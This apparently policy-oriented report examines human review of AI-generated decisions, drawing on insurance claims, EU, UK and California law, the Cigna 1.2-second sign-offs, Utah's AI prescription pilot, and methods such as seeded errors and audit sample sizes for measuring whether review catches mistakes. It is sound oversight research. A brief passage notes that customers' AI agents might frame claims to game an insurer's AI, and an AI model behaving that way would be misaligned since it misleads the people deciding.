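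The measures they rated most highly move work from the reviewer to the author. About 41% had seen colleagues start expecting authors to check their own changes before asking for a review, and 27% put this among the two most helpful measures. Giving reviewers more background on a change's purpose was rated almost as highly. These are opinions, and Newman and colleagues did not measure whether either practice improved reviews. At the insurer, the AI is the author, so the equivalent would be an automatic check, before a handler sees the draft, that it cites the customer's own policy and includes every required document.

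Reviewing only complex claims reduces the workload of the insurer's reviewers the most, provided that the insurer can sort the claims correctly. Overloaded organisations also tend to start reviewing selectively without deciding to. At the software company, the share of changes that no person reviewed rose from about a tenth to about a third. An organisation that decides in advance what may go unreviewed can choose the work where an error would do least harm, and then monitor the results. If it leaves the decision to tired reviewers, it won't know which work went unchecked. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any target for output.

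### Why added capacity may only buy time

In the table, every remedy that leaves intake alone eventually fails. Hiroki Naito makes a general argument of this in *Flow-by-Flow*. If the review load grows by a share *g* each year and capacity stays the same, the number of years until overload is

ln(capacity / load) / ln(1 + *g*)

The time until overload grows only with the logarithm of review capacity, so large increases in capacity delay it only slightly. If AI output grows 30% a year, doubling capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years. Adding the same number of reviewers each year postpones it further but can't prevent it. Halving the growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

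If the insurer combined the first three remedies in the table, and the tools also cut the time for complex claims by a quarter, it could handle 3,750 claims a week. Its claim volume would reach that number in about five years. The software company's pull requests tripled in little more than a year, and at that pace doubling its reviewer capacity would be enough for only about eight months.

On this argument, a lasting solution has to slow the growth in the amount of work that needs review. Some institutions that accept work from anyone have begun to limit submissions. According to *Flow-by-Flow*, the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting computer-science review and position papers without prior peer review in 2025, after a surge of submissions that arXiv attributed largely to AI-assisted writing. In 2026, it limited each submitter to two papers a month.

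Patent offices have used charges for longer. The European Patent Office charges extra for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth. After it raised its charges for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection, so examiners may not have had much less to examine. Outright limits can also fail for legal reasons. The US patent office adopted a limit of 25 claims per application in 2007 and withdrew it in 2009 after a court challenge.

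Naito proposes combining a limit per submitter with a score based on countable features, such as pages and references, and a cap on reviewers' hours. Submissions above the limits would go through a slow extra procedure. The cap on hours protects the depth of each review, but it can't prevent a backlog if too much work still gets in. In simulations, the three measures together postponed overload by a median of three years compared with adding capacity alone. If submitters learned to get round the score within about six years, the measures usually didn't delay overload any longer than adding capacity alone.

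Both the argument and the simulations rest on untested assumptions. The growth rates are guesses, based partly on one-off increases in output among researchers who started to use AI. There is no direct evidence that each submission will take longer and longer to review, and if it doesn't, limiting the number of submissions would be enough. Both also depend on compound growth continuing for years, which is impossible in many fields. For example, the number of claims an insurer receives depends mostly on how many policies it sells, not on how many letters an AI can draft. *Flow-by-Flow* excludes organisations with this kind of caseload, for which hiring and better tools may well keep up.

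Naito counts only human time as review capacity, which is the assumption that matters most for software. The software company's AI reviewers went from covering about a fifth of its changes to more than four fifths, so automated review can grow as fast as automated writing. Naito doesn't count automated review because a person accountable for the result would still have to verify the AI's verdict. That person could instead test the AI reviewer on a sample of changes and rely on it for the rest. This would take far less time, but it works only if the sample reliably shows what the AI misses.

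## What do laws and AI companies require, and who is answerable?

Before an insurer replaces its claims handlers with an AI reviewer, or sends routine claims out unread, it has to check whether it is allowed to. Several laws require a person somewhere in the process, but they differ in what triggers the requirement and whether the person has to act before the output takes effect. Most don't specify how thorough the check must be.

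| Rule | What triggers it | What the reviewer must be able to do | Point in the process | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Use of a high-risk AI system | Understand, monitor, override and stop the system | Not fixed, except that two people must confirm some biometric matches before anyone acts on them | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Publishing AI-written text on a matter of public interest without a label | Examine the substance and check the facts | Before publication, after the last substantive change by an AI | August 2026 |
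| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | Take the decision, or reconsider it | Before the decision, or afterwards if the person asks | May 2018 |
| UK data protection law, Articles 22A to 22D | The same | Play a meaningful part in the decision, or reconsider it | The same | February 2026 |
| California's SB 1120 | Refusing, delaying or changing care as medically unnecessary | Judge the clinical question, with a licence to do so | Before the refusal | January 2025 |

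### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act's main oversight duties concern "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring, education or credit assessment (Annex III), or because it is part of a regulated product (Annex I).

Article 14 concerns how the provider, the company that develops the system, designs it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the official text, requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable them to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, spot malfunctions, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. These requirements don't oblige a person to look at each output, so an organisation could comply by supervising the system instead of approving its decisions one by one.

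The exception is remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. According to the recital quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two may come from different organisations, and one may be the person operating the system. "Separately" suggests that the second person shouldn't just countersign. But the article doesn't expressly forbid showing the second person the first's conclusion, which is how most of the nurses' double-checks lost their independence. EU or national law can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

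The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a risk, keep logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. "Support" could be read to include enough time, but the article sets no maximum workload of the kind the European Data Protection Supervisor asks for in its checklist.

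The insurer's claims system would probably fall outside these duties, because Annex III's insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not claims settlement. An insurer that uses AI to price life policies would also have to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that this assessment has to describe the human oversight measures.

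None of these duties applies yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July, less than a week before the deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

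### Review in place of a label

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act has required organisations to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They can omit the label if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) define human review as a "deliberate examination of the substance" by people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, who must at least check the facts. A spelling check doesn't qualify, nor does a review by another AI, an editorial policy that exists only on paper, or an editor's cursory approval. If an AI makes a substantive change after the sign-off, the exception from labelling lapses. An editor who approves an article and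 then has an AI rewrite the opening must therefore review it again before publication or add the label.

The guidelines also ask the publisher to make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them, so readers who find a mistake know where to complain. Readers still can't tell from the text whether anyone checked it carefully, and a publisher that wants to avoid the label has a reason to overstate its review.

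A refusal letter isn't published, so the rule doesn't apply to the insurer's 1,000 drafts. It might cover an AI-written guide to flood claims on the insurer's website. If the insurer breaks the rule, the insurer itself faces the penalty. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that employees acting on their company's instructions are not themselves deployers, and that fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

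Human review doesn't remove the separate duty to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI, as the law firm Reed Smith points out in *Always read the label*. A customer who chats with an AI claims assistant must be told that it is an AI, unless this is obvious, even if a human handler checks its replies.

### When a score is already a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to many more organisations. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An insurer's refusal to pay for a burned-down house would very likely have such an effect. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the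 person can still demand human intervention, present their side of the case and contest the decision.

An organisation can therefore bring in a person either to make each decision or to deal with objections afterwards. If an insurer's handlers really decide each claim, the article doesn't apply. If the AI decides alone under the contract exception, the insurer needs someone to deal with customers who object.

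*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court, the CJEU, shows how little a person at the end of the process may matter. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this arrangement, because the lender that made the decision could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, denied having made any decision.

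The EU court closed the gap by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Bristows's summary, *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), the EU court relied on the German court's statement that a poor score led lenders to refuse in almost all cases.

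SCHUFA sold its scores to other companies, so the judgment doesn't settle whether an AI draft that an insurer produces and uses itself already counts as a decision when handlers nearly always approve it. But an insurer that relies only on having a handler in the process is taking a legal risk.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The Act's rules on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define the phrase, but organisations must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and the government can decide by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful.

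The rules on significant decisions taken by machine are less strict than before. An organisation may generally take such decisions if it informs the people concerned, lets them make representations, and allows them to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. These would apply to a travel insurer that refused a claim by machine because of the customer's medical history.

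The same section of the Act sets a lower standard for the intelligence services. For them, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The insurer that posts every letter at five o'clock unless the handler objects would meet that standard, but it would struggle to show that she was meaningfully involved in letters she never opened.

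The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new test in 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the reviewer must have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to challenge or override it. *Humans in the lead* (2026), by LOTI, the innovation office of London's local councils, adds that the review must be timely and competent.

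Practice seems to lag behind the rules. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes its main finding, that many of those who automate recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions", and reports that employers did not realise this. The American privacy group EPIC complains that the guidance covers an extremely narrow set of decisions. An employer that can describe its review as meaningful no longer owes applicants the safeguards, so employers have an incentive to describe their reviews generously.

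### Refusals of medical care in California

Since January 2025, California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has barred health insurers in the state from letting an AI deny, delay or change care as medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances.

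The Act restricts refusals, delays and changes, but not approvals. In effect, it routes decisions by who suffers from a mistake. A wrongful refusal harms the patient, while a wrongful approval costs the insurer, which is better able to protect itself. In the running example, if 12 of the insurer's 20 wrong drafts that week are refusals, a rule of this kind would send those 12 to a handler and let the eight overpayments through without review.

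### What AI companies ask of their customers

AI companies add conditions by contract. The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect in September 2025 listed insurance claims among its high-risk uses, along with fields such as law, health care and employment. When the model's output advised consumers or informed decisions about them, a qualified professional in the field had to review that output before it was final, and the business had to disclose that it used AI. The rule applied to output that reached consumers, not to dealings between businesses.

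OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including insurance, "without human review". It also banned tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

On a plain reading, Anthropic's rule would send every claim decision to a handler, including the 800 routine ones that, by Lijo's figures, were not worth reading. OpenAI's wording was less strict, because it did not fix when the review had to happen, and a claim for a cracked phone screen may not count as high-stakes. Neither policy set a minimum for how thorough the review had to be. The AI company has to enforce both policies, but it can rarely see whether a professional read the draft. A customer whose claim the insurer wrongly refused is not a party to the contract.

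### 1.2 seconds per claim

An insurer can have a qualified professional approve every refusal with almost no review. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (ProPublica, 2023) describes PxDx, a system used by the American health insurer Cigna. Software flagged tests and procedures that did not match the patient's diagnosis on Cigna's list, and a company doctor signed the refusals in batches. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

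That is about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. At four minutes per case, the same refusals would have taken 20,000 hours.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine, low-cost procedures, that it pays the vast majority of the claims automatically, and that the system simply matches codes and uses no AI. It also said that no one went without care, because the review happens after treatment. The last point is fair, but the patient may still have to pay the bill.

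If the software only matches codes, a doctor who opened each file might have changed few of the results. In that case, the doctor's judgement should have gone into writing the list of codes, where one correction would have applied to thousands of claims. The signatures did little except make it appear that a doctor had considered each patient. Cigna also could not count on patients to expose mistakes, because one of its own documents estimated that only 5% would appeal.

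A licensed doctor signed each refusal, so a rule that requires only a professional's approval would not have prevented them. SB 1120 also requires the professional to consider the patient's own circumstances. A regulator that obtained the timing data could argue that nobody does this in 1.2 seconds.

### The case against oversight rules

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them rest on the untested assumption that people can provide the oversight they call for.

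An agency can avoid restrictions on solely automated decisions by adding someone to rubber-stamp them. Giving that person real discretion may not help. In several US jurisdictions, judges who saw risk scores often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score. Under policies that require meaningful oversight, reviewers are supposed to understand the algorithm and weigh everything else they know. But Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more, and others in which risk scores led people to give risk more weight than they otherwise would.

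The evidence now looks more mixed than Green's article suggests, as the bail decisions in Dane County show. His practical conclusion, that an agency should assume oversight is ineffective until it has evidence that it works, holds up better than his description of the research.

Green also criticises some European and British guidance that treats decisions as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. At the insurer, a perfect reviewer would change only 20 of the 1,000 drafts. If a regulator expected her to change 10%, she would have to alter at least 80 correct drafts. Green argues that an agency should repair or abandon an algorithm that needs so many overrides.

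His second criticism is that oversight rules legitimize flawed systems. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use the score unless it changes some sentences, and then it has the influence that worried the court. Requiring discretion let the court approve the program without deciding whether it was good enough.

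Even perfect human review would not answer every objection to an AI system. Some people oppose police face recognition because it expands surveillance, and they would find the technology harder to resist if officers caught all of its errors.

### Institutional oversight

Green proposes shifting the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing. Some uses would be forbidden no matter how accurate the algorithm was. For other uses, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous, transparent tests.

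| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm where research shows a benefit |

The insurer's phone-screen claims belong at the bottom left. Green warns that too much human involvement there could make decisions worse, as in the break-even example.

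An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would have to test the combination first. It could begin with quick experiments on laypeople to find problems, then repeat them with the staff who will use the system, and keep monitoring after the launch. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green bases this partly on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

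This is a lot to ask of a small agency, and its tests can go out of date when the model is updated. A private insurer has no council to apply to, although its board or regulator could demand the same evidence. The AI Act adopts only part of the idea. Article 14 mentions automation bias, which many earlier rules did not, but it doesn't expressly require anyone to show that overseers catch errors.

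### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone", which is also the title of her 2019 article. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its builders. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators. They had misread the state of the reactor because a light on their control panel led them to believe that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

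In a more recent example that Green describes, police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a wrong face-recognition match. The three companies behind the technology blamed the officers for how they investigated. The police chief also blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", though he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer.

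The officers were also at fault, and Green concedes that they could have investigated more thoroughly. An error rate of 96% is a strong reason not to arrest anyone on a match alone. But other people chose the system, and they faced no comparable consequence.

The same thing could happen at the insurer without anyone intending it. If the company raised its intake to 1,300 claims a week without adding to its two handlers' combined 70 hours, they would have about 3.2 minutes per claim, when a proper check takes four. If one of them then approved a wrongful refusal, the log would show her name and the time, but not who set the intake. She should answer for how she used the minutes she had, and the manager who set the intake should answer for the shortage.

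European law partly supports this division. Article 26 makes the organisation responsible for choosing competent overseers and supporting them, but it doesn't stop an employer from disciplining the handler. The privacy professionals' association IAPP, in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, notes that if the technology causes harm, it will matter how far the overseer followed the instructions. If an organisation writes instructions that nobody has time to follow, it can use them to defend itself against its own staff.

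### What a named reviewer is good for

Even if Green is right about accuracy and the insurer's review leaves as many wrong decisions as before, there is still a case for naming a reviewer.

When a reviewer has a duty to check AI output, others can ask whether she fulfilled it. Sullivan & Cromwell had a rule on checking AI output, so the firm had to admit that its lawyers had broken it. Without such a rule, it would have been easier to blame the errors on the software.

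The handler can also leave a record that the AI's log doesn't contain. If she approves the output without comment, she adds only her name, but if she has to note which clause she relied on and which document she checked, a customer's lawyer has something specific to challenge.

A customer who objects needs to reach someone who can listen to new facts and change the result. The woman in the SCHUFA case had trouble finding such a person, because the company that understood the score said it had not made the decision. Naming a reviewer helps the customer only if the reviewer can explain the decision and has the power to reverse it. Some philosophers hold that decisions involving ethical judgement or personal circumstances require a human, whatever the error rates. Green accepts that individual justice requires this, but he doubts that a reviewer looking at an algorithm's recommendation provides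 it.

He is also sceptical of review on request, since it puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it. The insurer could be accountable without having a handler read all 1,000 drafts. It could make a claims director answerable for the system, record the grounds for each decision, and offer every refused customer a review by a handler with authority to pay. If 30 customers a week accepted and each case took an hour, this would take 30 hours, compared with 72 for reviewing everything. But his objection is still a serious one, because this wouldn't help wrongly refused customers who never came forward. When a refusal could leave someone without a home or a course of treatment, a handler needs to see the file before the letter goes out.

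## How can an organisation tell whether its review works, and when can it review less?

The insurer can see from its log that a handler approved a letter before it went out, but not whether she would have stopped a wrong one. If the handlers approve 99% of drafts unchanged, that could mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody is reading the drafts. Each row below describes 1,000 drafts, of which the handlers changed ten.

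| | Wrong before review | Errors corrected | Right drafts spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, careful reviewer | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor AI, inattentive reviewer | 50 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Excellent AI, overconfident reviewer | 2 | 0 | 10 | 12 |

The insurer can tell these apart only if it knows the right answer for at least some of the drafts. It can plant errors, or have someone decide a sample of claims again.

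### Planting known errors

An employee seeds an error by changing something that matters in a correct draft and putting the draft in the queue. Suppose the insurer plants five a week for eight weeks and its handlers catch 28 of the 40. Their catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 82%. If the AI makes 20 real errors a week, the handlers miss about four to nine of them. Estimating the catch rate to within five percentage points would take about 320 seeded errors, or more than a year at this pace. The software also has to withdraw each planted draft once the handler has decided, or a customer may receive a letter the insurer knew was wrong.

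Seeded errors may be easier to find than real ones. Suppose handlers catch 90% of wrong sums but only 30% of refusals based on the wrong policy. If half of the seeded errors are of each kind, the measured catch rate is 60%. But if four in five real errors involve the wrong policy, the true rate is 42%. The insurer can reduce this problem by seeding real errors that previously got past review, although it only has those that someone later noticed.

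Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors, especially if the same employee always alters the same field, or they may warn one another. One sign of this is that the catch rate rises while audits of real decisions still find as many errors as before.

Airports have tested baggage screeners with fake threats for decades. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether she caught it. Real bombs are so rare that an airport would otherwise have almost no data on how well its screeners find them.

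Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had shown that volunteers miss targets more often when the targets are rare. In 2013 they published tests of 125 newly trained American baggage screeners, who found a larger share of the threats in simulated bags when half the bags contained one than when 5% or fewer did. The screeners also got better at finding rare threats after a short period of frequent threats with feedback. Planting errors may therefore keep reviewers alert as well as measure how many errors they catch. But if an insurer's handlers already meet 20 errors a week, planting 20 more doubles that number, so the measured catch rate may be higher than it would be without planted errors.

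Planted images test only how a screener reads her screen. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Some of the items were on their bodies, so the result is weak evidence about bag screening in particular, but the test exposed failures that a planted image could not. The insurer could run a similar test by submitting an invented claim with a false invoice and following it through the whole process.

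### Deciding real cases again

In a blind second review, an expert decides a claim from the file without seeing the AI's draft or the handler's decision. Lijo calls an independent, blind audit "the key instrument" for measuring what AI saves, and wants the same audit of work done without AI. People also make mistakes without AI, so an organisation that audits only AI-assisted work can't tell how many of the errors it finds came from using AI.

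Overrides are the decisions that take the least work to check again. In the break-even example, the handler changed about 22 drafts a week. A colleague who decides those claims again will find that the handler was right on about 12 and wrong on about ten. Within a month, the insurer would know that her review was removing very few errors on balance.

Checking approvals takes much longer. The 978 drafts that the handler left unchanged contain eight errors, so a random weekly sample of 100 will contain none more than 40% of the time. After ten weeks, an auditor would have decided 1,000 claims again and found about eight errors, which is compatible with a catch rate between roughly 44% and 78%. The 40 seeded errors gave a narrower range for far less work, but only for artificial mistakes. The insurer could use seeded errors to track the catch rate from month to month, and slower audits to check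 whether those errors resemble real ones.

Time per item can show that no review took place, as with the doctors at Cigna who spent 1.2 seconds on each refusal. But a long time doesn't prove that a review was careful, because the handler may have left the file open over lunch. A record of whether she opened the customer's policy is more informative.

Customer complaints, like the software company's count of undone changes, cover only the errors that somebody notices, so they are more useful for learning which kinds of error get past review than for measuring how many do.

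### How many clean audits are enough?

Once the insurer can measure errors, it can ask whether the AI makes so few that review is no longer worthwhile. If the AI's error rate is *p* and its errors are independent, the chance that *k* randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*k*. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, this chance must be no more than 5%, so the insurer needs

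*k* ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

outputs without an error. For the rate of about 0.85% at which checking stops paying in Lijo's example, that is 352 drafts. An auditor who finds an error needs a larger sample to support the same conclusion:

| To show that the error rate is below | No errors found | One error found | Two errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
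| 0.85% | 352 | about 560 | about 740 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

The insurer has to choose the sample size in advance. If the auditor keeps sampling until the results look good, a system that is too error-prone will pass more than one time in 20.

A good AI can easily fail this test. The insurer's AI gets 0.5% of routine claims wrong, which is below the threshold, yet it has only a 17% chance of producing 352 correct drafts in a row. To have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 0.85%, the insurer would have to audit about 3,500 routine claims. At 15 minutes each, the audits would take about 875 hours. Dropping the review of routine claims would save 57 hours a week, so the insurer would recover that time in about 15 weeks.

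These numbers also hold only if the auditor catches every error. If she finds only 70% of errors, she needs about 500 clean drafts instead of 352.

The count starts again when the model or the mix of cases changes, because the audited drafts are evidence only about the system that produced them. Even a reworded prompt may matter, since *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording. If the insurer's supplier replaces the model every three months, the savings may never make up for the larger audit.

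The insurer can save some of this work by running the new model on claims it has already audited. If the new draft makes the same decision for the same reasons, the earlier verdict still holds, so a person only needs to check the drafts that differ. This test can't show how the new model will handle a kind of claim that was not in the sample.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is trying a staged reduction of review in medicine. Since January 2026, it has allowed an AI system made by Doctronic to handle prescription renewals for chronic conditions. The patient proves her identity, photographs the old label and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and changes in her health. The AI either recommends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence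 Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 permitted drugs, excludes controlled substances and sets out three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Doctors' review of the AI's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before a renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | A sample of 5–10% each month |

Phase one is a gate, phase two is an audit of everything and phase three is an audit of a sample. In every phase, patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor.

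In May, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before deciding the other 9%. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered the referral overly cautious in 31% of those cases.

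When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This figure is biased in the AI's favour, because a second doctor could turn a disagreement into an agreement, but nobody checked whether the first doctor had been wrong to agree. A blind second review of a sample of both agreements and disagreements would be fairer.

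The doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI failed to ask about a symptom, they might not learn of it. The doctors worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent evaluation.

Some of the other evidence is reassuring. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reported that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. If two doctors also disagree about 9% of renewals, the AI can hardly be expected to do better on this measure. About three months into the programme, the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in cases of disagreement as minor to moderate. However, the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

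The agreement names the measures for moving between phases, including the rate at which doctors agree with the AI, but its review protocol sets no threshold for any of them. Under the sampling rule, doctors will check about 180 renewals in phase one if 72% of the first 250 patients receive a recommended renewal, assuming one per patient. Even if none of those renewals contained a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 1.7%. Finding none through phase two would cover about 900 renewals and rule out rates above about one in 300.

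This evidence may no longer apply if the system is adjusted. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it had been too cautious. The company also hopes to add drugs. Both changes might help patients, but the AI would then be approving cases that it used to pass to a doctor, and the earlier audits would provide little evidence about those cases. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, similarly warned of "scope creep", because a supplier may be able to change a tool substantially after approval with less scrutiny than it first faced.

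In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the programme to be suspended immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the state made it. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. It added that each phase must show consistent safety before the next begins, and that the state can change or cancel the programme if the programme misses its safety benchmarks.

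Seven months after the launch, the programme was still in phase one, so there are no results yet on what happens when doctors stop reviewing renewals beforehand. Utah has nevertheless extended the approach. In October, Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that it also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI.

### What review costs and what it protects

Requiring a doctor to review every renewal also has drawbacks. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic pointed out that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. A patient who waits too long for a signature may run out of medicine. When an AI is already very accurate, a reviewer can introduce more errors than she removes.

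Lijo weighs time against errors by dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task. The result is the time lost per error at which the saving stops being worthwhile. In his example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors in 100 tasks, so it is worthwhile only if each error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. If the insurer stops spending 4.3 minutes on each routine claim, about three more errors will go uncaught per 1,000 claims, which is worthwhile if each takes up less than about 25 hours in total for everyone affected.

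An average cost can obscure rare but dangerous errors. If one of a month's 1,000 renewals is dangerous, a 10% sample has a one-in-ten chance of including it. Showing that dangerous errors occur in fewer than one in 10,000 cases would take about 30,000 audits with no such error found. Few organisations could do that many, so for these errors it makes more sense to limit what the AI may decide. Utah did this with controlled substances, and Doctronic left all injectable drugs off its list.

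The American College of Physicians argues that agreement between the AI and doctors doesn't by itself show that the tool is safe to use independently. It also points out that a request to renew a prescription can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. An audit that checks only whether the renewal was appropriate could miss that this chance was lost. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects to staged designs more generally, because human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

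Audit results can go out of date even if the organisation doesn't change its system. Reid and colleagues expect organisations' AI agents to deal increasingly with other parties' agents. If an insurer audited its AI on claims written by customers, the results may no longer apply once customers have their own agents write the claims, because those agents might present every claim in the form most likely to succeed.

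### Whether reviewers lose their skill

People who review less may also become worse at it. The best-known evidence is a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in a smaller share of examinations after their clinics had introduced it. Margondai and colleagues summarise the objections to this study. It covered only 19 doctors, and the patients examined before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect detection. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the scope, which is when they look for growths. The number of growths found per examination also did not fall significantly, although one would expect it to if the doctors had lost skill.

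Evidence from aviation is better established. Automation leaves pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakens their awareness of the situation and their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Reviewers need much the same abilities. But Margondai and colleagues cite two analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills. It is still unclear whether reviewing AI output is more like flying on autopilot or doing sums with a calculator.

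The insurer can act before settling this question. Its blind second reviews already require someone to decide claims without seeing the AI's draft, and it can rotate this work among its handlers. Nobody has tested whether deciding a few claims a week this way would preserve their skill, but the insurer needs the reviews anyway.

### Cutting back in a way that can be reversed

Suppose the insurer stops reviewing routine claims and audits a random 50 of them each week. It decides in advance to resume full review if it finds four or more errors in any four weeks of audits. At the current error rate of 0.5%, the chance of a false alarm in any four weeks is about 2%. If a new invoice format raises the rate to 3%, the rule has about an 85% chance of restoring review within the first four weeks after the change.

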